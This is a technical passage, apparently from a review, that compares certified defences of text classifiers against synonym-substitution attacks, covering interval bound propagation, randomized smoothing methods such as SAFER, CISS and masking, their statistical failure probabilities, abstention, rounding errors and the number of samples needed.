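The argument works if the attacker may change every word and all synonyms of a word share one list. The pool is then identical for every attacked text, much as in SAFER's small clusters. But such lists require synonyms of synonyms to count as synonyms, which is the condition that put "good" and "terrible" in the same class.

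WordDP's certified accuracies on IMDB and AG News appear only as curves, and these doubts are a good reason not to estimate values from them. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy on attacked texts whose originals had certificates. WordDP's best figure on AG News was 71.9%, compared with 64.7% for SAFER. If the certificates were valid and the attack used only substitutes from the synonym table, failures would not be this common. However, the attack, PWWS, takes its substitutes from WordNet, a lexical database, and also swaps named entities. Substitutes from outside the table could therefore explain WordDP's failures, as they probably do for SAFER.

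The same paper wrongly describes IBP as a defence without a certificate, so it reports only IBP's accuracy under attack (72.2% on IMDB and 82.3% on AG News), which shouldn't be compared with certified accuracies.

### The results dataset by dataset

The table below collects the main certified results. Rows are directly comparable only if they share a dataset and an entry in the "Test" column, which names the paper or method behind the experiment. The sample count is n, and α is the accepted probability of a false certificate. A dash means the paper's main text gives no value.

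| Dataset | Test | Method and base model | Attacker | Inputs | n | α | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SAFER | IBP, CNN | all words, cosine table | 1,250 | none | 0 | 79.74% |
| IMDB | SAFER | SAFER, CNN | all words, cosine table | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 81.16% |
| IMDB | SAFER | SAFER, BERT | all words, cosine table | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 87.35% |
| IMDB | CISS | IBP, CNN | all words, unfiltered neighbour table | – | none | 0 | 68.60% |
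| IMDB | CISS | SAFER, BERT | all words, unfiltered neighbour table | – | – | 0.001 | 69.20% |
| IMDB | CISS | CISS, BERT | all words, unfiltered neighbour table | – | 30,000 | 0.001 | 76.45% |
| IMDB | Text-CRS | SAFER, BERT | synonyms, radius not stated | 500 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 86.4% |
| IMDB | Text-CRS | CISS, BERT | synonyms, radius not stated | 500 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 84.8% |
| IMDB | Text-CRS | Text-CRS, BERT | synonyms, radius not stated | 500 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 89.6% |
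| SST-2 | RanMASK | masking, RoBERTa | any change to 2 words (probably 1) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | over 50% |
| SST-2 | Xu and colleagues | linear relaxation, one-layer transformer | up to 6 synonym swaps | full test set | none | 0 | 77.4% |
| AG News | RanMASK | masking, RoBERTa | any change to 5 words (probably 4) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | over 50% |
| AG News | Text-CRS | SAFER, BERT | synonyms, radius not stated | 500 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 92.0% |
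| AG News | Text-CRS | CISS, BERT | synonyms, radius not stated | 500 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 86.8% |
| AG News | Text-CRS | Text-CRS, BERT | synonyms, radius not stated | 500 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 92.8% |
| SNLI | Jia and colleagues | IBP, bag of words | all hypothesis words, filtered neighbour table | 9,824 | none | 0 | 72.7% |

The table compares deterministic and randomized methods under the same attacker on only one of the four datasets, IMDB. In both of those tests, IBP with a CNN and SAFER have similar certified accuracy unless SAFER uses both BERT and the sparser synonym table.

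Linear relaxation has clearly better SST-2 results than masking, but the two are hard to compare because the masking certificate, from Zeng and colleagues, covers a very different attacker, who may replace one or two words with anything. The base model is RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The masking rows also rely on a condition that can certify inputs it should not, so their "over 50%" is optimistic even for the smaller budgets in brackets.

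On AG News, only smoothing methods can be compared, because the IBP results of Huang and colleagues are for typos rather than word substitutions. On SNLI, the only certified figures come from deterministic methods.

SAFER, CISS and Text-CRS each came first in the test run by their own developers. This can happen without cheating, because researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals and choose a synonym table and a measure that suit it. SAFER trails CISS by seven points on IMDB in one of these tests and leads it by 1.6 in another, so a lead of a few points in any one test is weak evidence that a method is better. In a fair comparison, a neutral group would tune IBP and smoothing on the same synonym table and report clean accuracy for both.

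### Text length

A longer text isn't necessarily harder to certify with IBP. A bag-of-words network averages the word vectors, and the interval for that average is the average of the words' intervals, so doubling the number of words doesn't widen it. Length hurts more in an LSTM, where each extra word adds a step at which the bounds can loosen.

With SAFER, extra words in a text reduce the margin only if they come from large clusters. It therefore works well on long texts when the synonym table is sparse and most clusters are small, but poorly when the table is dense. This is consistent with the 18-point drop on IMDB.

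With masking, the number of changed words that a certificate can cover barely depends on the text's length. When 90% of the words are masked, the limit is six changed words for both a 40-word text and a 200-word text. Six words is a sizable part of a news item but a very small part of a film review, and the attack on one IMDB review in Jia and colleagues' paper changed 15. Masking 95% of a 200-word review would raise the limit to about a dozen words, but the model would have to classify the review from only ten words.

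Voting works better on longer texts in some tasks. Zeng and colleagues split the AG News test set by length and masked 90% of the words. Clean accuracy, which limits certified accuracy, was 80.0% for items of 11 to 20 words and 90.2% for items of more than 50. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 93.1% and 95.1% on the same groups, so masking lowered accuracy by about 13 points on the short items and about five on the long ones. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack also rose with length, from 30.4% to 66.3%.

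On SST-2, with 30% of the words masked, accuracy under the same attack hardly changed with length, at 12.5% for sentences of up to ten words and 15.2% for those of more than 40. Zeng and colleagues suggest that longer news items contain more topic words, while longer sentences contain hardly any more sentiment words.

### Number of classes

Extra classes make certification harder for every method, because the correct label has to outscore more incorrect ones. With IBP, a loose bound on any one incorrect label's score is enough to prevent certification.

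The number of inputs that smoothing certifies depends heavily on the rule that turns votes into a certificate. RanMASK and CISS require the leading label to get more than half the votes, so they can't certify a news item whose leading label gets 45%. SAFER's margin rule can certify that item if the runner-up is far enough behind.

Overlap between classes probably matters more than the number of classes. AG News has four classes and IMDB has two, yet all three smoothing methods in Zhang and colleagues' test scored higher on AG News. Sports and business stories use different vocabulary. The five Amazon labels are presumably star ratings, and a swap between near-synonyms such as "good" and "great" might be the only difference between a four-star and a five-star review. Votes on such a review will split between neighbouring labels, and the intervals for those labels' scores will overlap.

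### Why entailment is hard for masking

An SNLI hypothesis has about eight words. If the attacker may change only the hypothesis and the defender masks only the hypothesis, the share of votes the leading label needs depends on how many of the eight words each masked copy keeps.

| Words kept | 1 word changed | 2 words changed | 3 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 62.5% | over 75% | over 87.5% |
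| 2 | over 75% | over 96.4% | impossible |
| 3 | over 87.5% | impossible | impossible |
| 4 or more | impossible | impossible | impossible |

To certify any input, the model must judge entailment from at most three words of the hypothesis. For the premise "A man sleeps on a bench" and the hypothesis "The man on the bench is wide awake", the correct answer is contradiction, and almost all the evidence is in the last word. With three words kept, five out of eight copies hide "awake". The model would have to answer "contradiction" in nearly all of those copies too, without that evidence.

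To certify any text, masking must hide each word in more than half of the copies. This usually isn't a problem for news items, but it often is for entailment pairs, because one negation, number or verb can reverse the relation between two sentences.

Zeng and colleagues masked only 15% of the words on SNLI and 30% on IMDB. Both rates are too low to certify a prediction against even one changed word, and they report accuracy under attack for both datasets. On SNLI, masking with a majority vote kept 21.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, compared with 3.9% for ordinary RoBERTa.

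SAFER's random replacements might do better because they would keep the deciding word or a related word in every copy. If all eight words had an overlap of 0.95, the shift bound would be 0.34, and a lead of 67 points would be enough to certify the input. But the neighbour sets contain synonyms of synonyms, and in a short hypothesis one inexact replacement can change the right answer. None of the smoothing papers in the table reports a certified accuracy on SNLI.

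IBP gives the network every word in the input, representing each as a range of vectors that covers the word and its listed substitutes. The network can still use "awake" if none of its listed synonyms has a vector close to that of "asleep". Jia and colleagues certified 72.7% accuracy on SNLI against any number of swaps in the hypothesis, using a network that does little more than average word vectors.

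## What a probabilistic certificate promises, and when the procedure abstains

Smoothing proofs assume the vote share p is known. In practice, one usually has to estimate p from a random sample, and an unlucky sample can make the leading label look safer than it is.

### The test behind a SAFER certificate

SAFER certifies a text if the following margin is above zero:

Δ = (vote share of the correct label) − (highest vote share of any other label) − 2q,

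where q is the shift bound. Ye and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that Δ is zero or less, so that the text isn't certifiable. They draw n random copies, compute an estimate Δ̂ from the observed votes, and reject the null hypothesis only if

Δ̂ > 2·√((ln(1/α) + ln C) / (2n)),

where C is the number of labels and α is the failure probability. If the test doesn't reject, the text gets no certificate.

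The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its true value. The chance that one label's observed share is too high by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), and the same bound holds for it being too low. C such errors could make the test wrong, because the correct label's share could be too high or any other label's share too low. Setting C × exp(−2nε²) equal to α and solving for ε gives the square root. The factor of 2 allows for the correct label's share being too high by ε while another label's is too low by ε.

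With Ye and colleagues' settings of α = 0.01 and n = 5,000, the required margin is about 0.046 for two labels. For the earlier text with two changeable words and q = 0.19, the true vote share must be above 69%, but the sampled share must be above 71.3%, or at least 3,566 of the 5,000 votes.

The failure probability limits the chance of a false certificate, but not the chance of abstaining on a certifiable text. If the true vote share were 71%, the text would be certifiable, but this test would abstain about two times in three.

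### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Most later work on smoothing uses a tighter calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n copies vote for a label, the lower bound on its true vote share is

p_low = the smallest p for which the chance of k or more votes exceeds α.

With two labels, the certificate holds if p_low − q > 1/2. In the example above, about 3,530 votes would be enough, compared with 3,566 under SAFER's test.

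The difference between the Clopper–Pearson bound and SAFER's margin matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous. If the true share is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so a unanimous vote gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of p_low = α^(1/n). For 5,000 copies and α = 0.01, that is 99.9%, while SAFER's margin gives only about 97.7%. A text with thirteen changeable words, each with an overlap of 0.95, needs a true vote share of nearly 98.7% to be certified. With 5,000 copies, SAFER's test can't certify such a text even if every copy agrees, but the Clopper–Pearson bound can certify it with about 4,950 votes.

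The Clopper–Pearson bound is still more cautious than it has to be, as Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. A sample of n votes has only n + 1 possible results, so the bound can take only n + 1 values. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the highest is 93.3%. If the true share is 95%, the bound can never exceed it, so the allowed error probability α goes unused.

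Voráček's remedy is to draw one more random number, w, between 0 and 1, and use it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. After a unanimous vote of 100 copies, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n), which is 94.0% for w = 0.5 and 95.5% for w = 0.1. He proves that no valid interval for this problem is tighter. The drawback is that, of two runs with identical votes, one can produce a certificate and the other not, only because they drew different values of w.

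### What α covers

α is the maximum probability, over the random draws, that the procedure issues a false certificate for a fixed input and classifier. The input has to be fixed before the draws. If an operator reused a random seed and an attacker learned it, the attacker could search for texts on which those draws produce a false certificate.

Setting α = 0.01 limits to 1% the chance that the test certifies a text that isn't certifiable, but it doesn't give the probability that an issued certificate is false. As Voráček notes, confidence intervals guarantee nothing about an individual estimate after the fact. Suppose a test with an error rate of exactly 1% runs on 1,000 texts that aren't certifiable. It issues about ten certificates, all false. If the same test runs on 1,000 texts that pass comfortably, it issues about 1,000 certificates, all true. The share of issued certificates that are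 false therefore depends on the mix of texts, which α doesn't describe.

A text whose certificate is false in this sense may still be robust. SAFER's null hypothesis is that the margin Δ is too small, and because q allows for the least favourable classifier, Δ can be too small even when no successful attack exists. The chance of certifying a text that some allowed swap defeats is therefore at most α and probably much smaller.

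A single test uses up the whole allowed failure probability, α. Voráček points out that if 100,000 samples turn out to be too few, one can't draw more and test again at the same α. An operator who ran up to ten tests at α = 0.01, retrying after each failure, could have a 9.6% chance of issuing a false certificate. To keep the total at 1%, the operator would have to divide that 1% among the attempts in advance.

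### The chance that a random swap succeeds

Yang and colleagues estimate a different probability that is easy to confuse with α. They ask what share of the texts in a perturbation set a model labels correctly, and call this share PR. They sample N of these texts at random and count the correct answers. To get within ε of the true PR with probability 1 − δ, they need

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

or about 26,500 texts for an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence. In this formula δ does the job that α does in smoothing. PR itself describes the model and would stay the same if the estimate were perfect.

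A model can have a high PR and still be easy to attack. Attacks made BERT misclassify more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet Yang and colleagues found that a random substitution left the label correct with probability above 0.9 for more than 90% of the perturbation sets they examined. An attacker needs only one variant that the model misclassifies, and if a review has 10³¹ variants, there are 10²⁹ of these even when the model classifies 99% correctly.

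A smoothing vote share resembles a PR because both come from counting labels on randomly altered texts, but smoothing then uses the shift bound q to allow for the worst swap. If a SAFER certificate at α = 0.01 is true, no allowed swap changes the smoothed classifier's label, so α is not the share of swaps that succeed.

### Certifying a whole test set

Because α applies to each input separately, errors can accumulate over a test set. At α = 0.01, the expected number of false certificates among 1,250 inputs is at most 12.5 if none of the inputs is certifiable, and at most 2 if only 200 of them aren't certifiable.

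SAFER probably issues fewer false certificates than this limit allows, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible vote share and so overstates the risk. With two labels and 5,000 copies, the binomial distribution gives a false-certificate chance of at most about 0.05%, or fewer than one expected among 1,250 reviews. The Clopper–Pearson bound has less slack, so its actual error rate should be closer to α.

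Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) use the higher-risk end of that range in *CERT-ED*. They smooth a text classifier by randomly deleting words and report how many word edits each prediction can withstand. They certify all 25,000 IMDB test reviews at 95% confidence, so up to 1,250 of the reported edit counts could be too high.

A researcher who wants every certificate in a test set to be true at once can divide α by the number of inputs. For 1,250 inputs and a total failure probability of 0.01, each test runs at α = 0.000008. With 5,000 copies, SAFER's margin rises only from about 0.046 to about 0.071, because the margin depends on α through a logarithm. With two labels, the leading label needs about 1.2 percentage points more of the vote, so only texts that had passed narrowly would lose their certificates. For a million inputs, the margin would be 0.087.

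There is a milder correction for someone who cares about the certified accuracy and not about each certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on m test inputs is at least

(1 / (1 − α)) × (A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m)),

where A is the share of inputs that the procedure labels correctly and certifies. For SAFER with BERT on IMDB, A is 87.35%, α is 0.01 and m is 1,250. With ρ = 0.01, the true certified accuracy on those reviews is at least 86.2%. Cohen and colleagues applied the correction to 500 images at α = 0.001 and found a negligible difference. So the failure probability is rarely a good reason to distrust a lead of several points between two methods.

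### When the procedure abstains

SAFER's test compares votes against the correct label, so it can measure certified accuracy but can't be used on a new review whose correct label is unknown. A deployed system has to identify the leading label from the votes, and sometimes the votes aren't enough to do that.

Cohen and colleagues, who work with images and normally distributed noise, use separate procedures for predicting and certifying. The prediction procedure labels n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most common labels. It returns the more common one if a lead that large would occur with probability at most α when both labels were equally likely, and otherwise abstains. At α = 0.001 and n = 100, with two labels, a vote of 67 to 33 is enough but 66 to 34 isn't. The procedure returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true leading label with probability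 at most α.

To certify a prediction, Cohen and colleagues draw 100 copies to guess the leading label, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its vote share. Using the same votes for both steps would favour labels that happened to do well in the sample. The procedure abstains if the lower bound is 50% or less, which can easily happen if the first guess was wrong. Otherwise it returns the label and the size of the attack it withstands.

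The same approach works for word substitution, although the perturbation set is then usually fixed in advance, so a text can get a label without a certificate. With q = 0.19, two labels, 5,000 copies in the second batch and α = 0.01, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives these outcomes:

| Votes for the label under test | Lower bound on its vote share | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,530 or more | above 69% | a label and a certificate |
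| about 2,580 to 3,530 | between 50% and 69% | a label only |
| fewer than about 2,580 | 50% or less | an abstention |

A procedure can also return a label every time instead of abstaining. Huang, Marchant and colleagues use 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify. If the two batches disagree, which they describe as unlikely, they report the prediction with a certified radius of zero edits. However, a prediction from a close vote may not be the smoothed classifier's true leading label.

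Certified accuracy counts every abstention as a failure. Cohen and colleagues also count abstentions as failures when they report clean accuracy, as in their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All three rows use α = 0.001.

| Copies per image | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

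Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 points, of which 4 became correct answers and 7 became mistakes. The smoothed classifier was wrong on most of the images where the vote was close. An abstention can therefore be a useful warning, much as low confidence was in the certified CNN of Jia and colleagues.

How a paper counts abstentions can also change the accuracy it reports. With 100 copies, accuracy is 65% over all images but 74% over the images that received an answer. Reporting only the second figure would make a small sample of copies look better than a large one. A comparison with an IBP network, which always answers, should therefore use accuracy over all images.

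### The certified classifier and the one that runs

A smoothing certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which returns the label with the highest true vote share. Nobody can run that classifier on a long text, so the deployed system draws a new random sample of copies for each text it receives. It can therefore abstain or return the wrong label even when the text's certificate is true.

This matters most when an attacker has altered the text. Suppose the original has a true vote share of 72% and q is 0.19. The certificate is valid, but the attacker might lower the share to 53%. If the system takes a simple majority of 100 fresh votes, it returns the wrong label about a quarter of the time. If it uses Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure at α = 0.001, it almost never returns the wrong label but abstains more than 99% of the time.

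Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could force their procedure to abstain in this way. With a spam filter that delivers every message it can't classify, an abstention would help the attacker as much as a wrong label. If the filter used the base classifier's label instead, the user would get an answer without a certificate.

They suggest certifying only inputs that keep a clear lead after the attack. If SAFER required p − q to be above 0.6 instead of 0.5, every allowed text would keep at least 60% of the votes. With 1,000 fresh copies, the prediction procedure would then abstain on at most about one attacked text in a thousand. But fewer inputs would qualify, so certified accuracy would fall. SAFER's published certified accuracies use the weaker condition, so they don't directly give the accuracy of a deployed system that votes with only a few copies.

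IBP doesn't have this problem, because the certified network is the one that answers the user.

### Should a safety proof depend on chance?

People who want a proof because attacks keep breaking untested defences may find it odd to accept one that can be wrong by chance. Anyone who receives a probabilistic certificate also has to trust that the issuer didn't rerun the procedure until it passed.

Supporters of smoothing can reply that the risk of a false certificate from unlucky draws is easy to make very small. Lowering α from one in a hundred to one in a billion only doubles SAFER's margin at 5,000 copies, from about 0.046 to 0.093. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy wasn't very sensitive to α. A sceptic can also rerun the test with fresh random draws. If two independent tests at α = 0.01 must both pass, the chance of a false certificate is at most one in 10,000.

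Certificates for short texts can sometimes be deterministic. Voráček mentions that this is possible when the random noise has few enough possible values to try them all. Masking all but two words of an eight-word hypothesis gives only 28 copies. Masking all but four words of a 40-word news item gives 91,390, which is fewer than the 100,000 random samples that researchers usually draw. Running every copy gives the exact vote share, so the failure probability is zero and the classifier that runs is identical to the ideal one. A 200-word review with 20 words left unmasked has more than 10²⁶ masked copies, which is too many to run.

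A very small α doesn't help if the assumptions behind it fail. The draws have to be independent, and the base classifier must not change between queries. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another label afterward. A more realistic case is a language model that its owner updates after a customer has certified some inputs. A deterministic certificate would also become invalid if someone changed the network's weights, but the owner of an IBP network controls those weights.

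### Rounding errors and refusals

Deterministic certificates have weaknesses too. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail when a computer carries it out, because computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited this in image classifiers by finding altered images that changed the label even though they were just inside the distance a deterministic verifier had certified. They propose rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step, so that the computed interval always contains the true one. Slightly reducing every certified distance isn't a reliable fix, because the error depends on the data and on how many operations the model performs. Voráček and Hein agree that rounding isn't a fundamental problem for verifiers of this kind.

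The attack would probably be much harder with word substitution, because an attacker can't adjust a synonym by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, to land just inside a certified distance. Rounding could make an IBP certificate for text false only if the bound on the correct label's lead were extremely close to zero. Still, an IBP certificate is strictly a proof only if the software controls its rounding.

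Smoothing can fail through rounding too. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that takes a number x, subtracts 210/255 from it, adds 210/255 back, and checks whether the result is exactly x. With exact arithmetic, it always would be. On a computer, nearly all noisy copies of 210/255 pass the check, but only 46% of noisy copies of zero do. Smoothing therefore certifies the label of 210/255 for every point within a distance of 1.26, even though zero is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

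The proof fails because rounding leaves a trace of the starting point in each noisy copy, so two starting points share fewer copies than the theory assumes. Voráček and Hein propose a sampling method that avoids the problem for images with almost no extra computation. On the ordinary image classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the usual method, so the error may seldom matter unless someone exploits it deliberately.

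SAFER and masking shouldn't have this problem, because they choose words or positions from finite lists and don't add decimal noise. Rounding inside BERT doesn't affect their proofs, which allow any base classifier that gives identical copies the same output. CISS is more exposed because rounding could, in principle, affect both its normally distributed noise and its interval bounds.

Deterministic verifiers also fail to certify some robust inputs, as IBP did with layer B in the worked example. Running IBP again gives the same result, so the owner needs a tighter verifier or a different network. Smoothing can fail to certify a robust input because the sample was too small or because q was too large for any vote to be enough. Drawing more copies can help only when the sample was too small.

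## How many random samples a certificate needs

Smoothing methods for text typically draw 5,000 to 100,000 random copies of each input. Many inputs would get the same certificate from a few hundred. More copies only bring the observed vote share closer to the true one, and once the two are close, the shift bound q usually limits what a certificate can cover.

### Sample counts in the published methods

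| Method | Copies to choose the label | Copies to certify it | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | none | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| WordDP | none | – | – |
| RanMASK | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| Text-CRS | 100 | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| CERT-ED | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 |

Ye and colleagues don't need a separate batch of random texts to choose the label, because SAFER's test starts from the correct label. WordDP uses the same random texts to choose the label and to certify it. Wang and colleagues run the model once on the original text and once on each of n random texts, but the main text of their paper doesn't give values for n or α.

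Choosing the label takes few copies. With two labels and a true vote share of 70% for the top one, a majority vote over 100 copies is almost never wrong. At 60% it is wrong about 2% of the time, but a text with a 60% share can be certified only if q is below 0.1. The 1,000 copies used in RanMASK and CERT-ED are therefore more than enough if they serve only to find a label worth certifying.

To save time, both Zeng and colleagues and Huang, Marchant and colleagues cut the number of copies to 100 when they attack their classifiers. Their accuracies under attack are therefore based on a noisier vote than their certificates are.

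### What more copies buy

With two labels, SAFER certifies a text if the observed vote share of the correct label is above

1/2 + q + √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

The last term is the allowance for an unlucky sample. For q = 0.3 and α = 0.01, the requirement falls like this:

| Copies (n) | Observed vote share needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 91.5% |
| 1,000 | 85.1% |
| 5,000 | 82.3% |
| 20,000 | 81.2% |
| 100,000 | 80.5% |

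Halving the allowance for sampling error takes four times as many copies, and the required vote share stays above 80% however many copies are used. Going from 200 copies to 5,000 lowers the requirement by nine percentage points, but going from 5,000 to 100,000 lowers it by less than two more, which helps only texts whose vote share falls in that narrow range.

The number of copies a text needs depends on how far its vote share is above 1/2 + q. If the observed share is ten percentage points above that threshold, 265 copies are enough. A five-point margin takes 1,060 copies, and a one-point margin takes about 26,500.

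Extra labels barely change this. With five labels, as in the Amazon data, SAFER's required margin at 5,000 copies is 0.050 instead of 0.046.

### The ceiling on a unanimous vote

When all n sampled copies receive the same label, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that label's probability reaches its maximum, α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, this maximum is 93.3% for 100 copies and 99.3% for 1,000.

The table converts this into numbers of words for masking, using a 100-word text with ten words left unmasked and the plain rule p − q > 1/2. The last column gives the fewest samples that are enough for a certificate at α = 0.001 if all of them agree.

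| Words the attacker changes | True vote share needed | Fewest copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 60.0% | 14 |
| 2 | over 69.1% | 19 |
| 3 | over 77.3% | 27 |
| 4 | over 84.8% | 43 |
| 5 | over 91.6% | 79 |
| 6 | over 97.8% | 307 |
| 7 | impossible | none |

With 100 copies, we can certify at most five changed words, and with 1,000 we can certify six. Even a million copies can't certify seven, because q is above 1/2 when seven words change.

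Using more copies lowers the share that must agree to certify a sixth word, from at least 99.2% with 1,000 copies to about 97.9% with 100,000. But a text whose true share is 95% is certified for only five words with either number of copies.

CERT-ED's results show the same limit in real data. It deletes each word independently with a fixed probability r, so d changed words all disappear from a copy with probability rᵈ. Even a unanimous vote can certify d changes only while rᵈ is above one half. The same limit applies if the attacker may also insert and delete words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report these median numbers of certified edits for a collection of spam and ordinary emails and for IMDB:

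| Deletion rate | Limit for any vote | Median, emails | Median, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 68 | 25 | 6 |

At deletion rates of 80% and 90%, the median email has already reached the limit, so more copies can't raise its number of certified edits. At 95%, a unanimous vote of 4,000 copies would certify 13 edits. The median is 10 because the votes on the median email were split, which put the leading label's lower bound between 90% and 93%.

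IMDB is further from the limit, but sampling isn't the main reason. At a deletion rate of 90%, certifying two edits requires a vote share of 69%, and certifying three requires 77%. With 4,000 copies, the allowance for sampling error is only about one percentage point, so more copies would give the median review a third certified edit only if its share were already almost 77%. A better base classifier would help more. Deleting more words raises the limit but lowers clean accuracy on IMDB, from 89.6% at a deletion rate of 80% to 68.0% at 99%.

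The radius formulas in Text-CRS and CISS have no fixed ceiling. In both, an attack can make each noisy copy more or less likely but never impossible, so stronger evidence of unanimity always supports a larger radius. For Text-CRS with lists of 50 synonyms, two labels and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 20 with 100 copies, 43 with 1,000, 66 with 10,000 and 89 with 100,000, so each tenfold increase adds about 23. This is a reason to draw 100,000 copies, but only for texts on which the model gives almost every copy the same label.

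For CISS at α = 0.001, a unanimous vote certifies robustness to movements of up to 2σ with 300 copies and 3.5σ with 30,000. In its developers' tests on IMDB, certified accuracy was only about one point higher in the main run with 30,000 copies than in the quick run with 300, though the runs may have differed in other ways.

### Drawing fewer copies

The sample counts in the table above are the same for every input, which wastes samples on texts that are easy to certify and on texts that have no realistic chance of being certified. The savings given here are calculated for SAFER with two labels, q = 0.3 and α = 0.01, not measured in experiments on text or images.

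SAFER's q doesn't depend on the votes, so it can be computed before the model runs. If q is 1/2 or more, no vote can certify the text, so there is no need to draw the 5,000 copies.

For other texts, a small first batch can set the size of the second. Suppose the classifier gives 95 of the first 100 copies the same label. The true share is probably near 95%, and with 300 fresh copies the text needs only 89.4% to pass, so it will very likely pass with 400 copies in total instead of 5,000. The failure probability stays at α because the operator fixes the size of the second batch before drawing it and leaves the first batch out of the test. If only 70 of the first 100 copies had received that label, the operator could give up immediately. Giving up never adds to the risk of a false certificate, though it may mean missing a true one.

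Sampling can sometimes stop early without changing the result. With 5,000 copies, a text needs 4,116 votes for its label, which is impossible after 885 votes against it. If the label's true share of the votes is 60%, this happens after about 2,200 copies.

Stopping early with a certificate requires dividing α among the looks, as with any repeated test. One valid plan is to look after 200, 1,000 and 5,000 copies, with a third of α for each look. The required shares are then 92.6%, 85.7% and 82.5%. A text with a true share of 95% passes at the first look more than nine times in ten and needs about 260 copies on average. The plan raises the final requirement from 82.3% to 82.5%, which seems well worth it unless most of the texts are borderline.

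Operators can also reuse votes. Zeng and colleagues, for example, compute a single lower bound on the vote share and then test one changed word, two changed words and so on against it. This needs no new copies and no correction to α, since every test relies on the same bound.

Using one batch both to choose the label and to certify it requires a small correction. With two labels, SAFER's existing allowance covers this correction. A false certificate for either label requires its observed share to exceed its true share by more than the allowance. The chance of this is at most α/2 for each label, so at most α in total. When deployed, SAFER could therefore certify whichever label is more common in the batch without extra copies. Merging the selection and certification batches would reduce the number of copies by a sixth for RanMASK and a fifth for CERT-ED.

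### Counting every copy instead of sampling

For a short text, one can run the model on every masked copy instead of sampling. Zeng and colleagues dismiss this as computationally intractable, using the example of a 20-word text with five masked words, for which they count 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 masked copies. But this counts each set of five words once for every order in which they could be picked, so there are only 15,504 different copies.

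For some of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, exact counting would have taken less computation than sampling. Masking 80% of a 20-word sentence leaves four words, which gives 4,845 possible copies, fewer than the 6,000 they draw per sentence. 80% is one of the two masking rates at which they report their best certificates on SST-2.

The number of words left unmasked matters most. The table gives the longest text one can handle exactly with a given number of model runs.

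| Words left unmasked | Up to 5,000 runs | Up to 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 words | 447 words |
| 3 | 32 words | 85 words |
| 4 | 20 words | 40 words |
| 5 | 16 words | 28 words |

Checking every masked copy looks practical for short texts. A 40-word news item with 95% of its words masked has only 780 possible copies. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on AG News, clean accuracy was 85.8% at that rate and 91.1% with 90% masked, a drop of about five points. Film reviews are much less promising. A 200-word review with two words left has a manageable 19,900 copies, but no model can reliably judge a review from two words.

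Random deletion is harder to count exactly because the number of surviving words varies. Huang, Marchant and colleagues note that the work grows exponentially with the length of the text. A 40-word text has about a trillion possible copies, but most are very unlikely. At a deletion rate of 95%, the 102,091 copies with at most four surviving words have a combined probability of 95.2%. One could run the classifier on only those copies and count the rest as votes against the label. This gives a deterministic lower bound on the vote share that is at most 4.8 percentage points too low.

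WordDP's original design draws each random text with a probability that depends on the model's scores for every text in the pool, so one would have to run the model on all of them before drawing any. One could then compute the exact average without sampling. Wang and colleagues' practical version draws texts uniformly and weights their scores afterwards. However, the weights can reach about 3.3 at ε = 1.5, while the allowance for sampling error is calculated for values between 0 and 1. Keeping the stated allowance at that setting would require about 11 times as many texts.

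With SAFER, the number of copies is the product of the sizes of the neighbour sets. Three words with 100 neighbours each give a million copies, so exact counting works only for texts with very few changeable words or very small neighbour sets.

A simple enough base classifier would avoid this. Suppose it gives every word a whole-number score between −100 and 100 and labels a text by the sign of the total. Because the random replacements are independent, one can go through the text word by word and track the probability of each possible total. For 200 words with 100 neighbours each, there are at most 40,001 totals, and the calculation takes under a billion additions. Apart from rounding, the result is the exact vote share over up to 10⁴⁰⁰ copies. This method doesn't work for BERT, because its response to one word depends on all the others.

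## What a certificate costs per input

IBP computes a certificate with about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, while the smoothing methods run the model thousands of times on each text. Whether this difference matters depends on the size of the model and on whether the owner certifies a test set once or classifies new messages continuously.

### Counting forward passes

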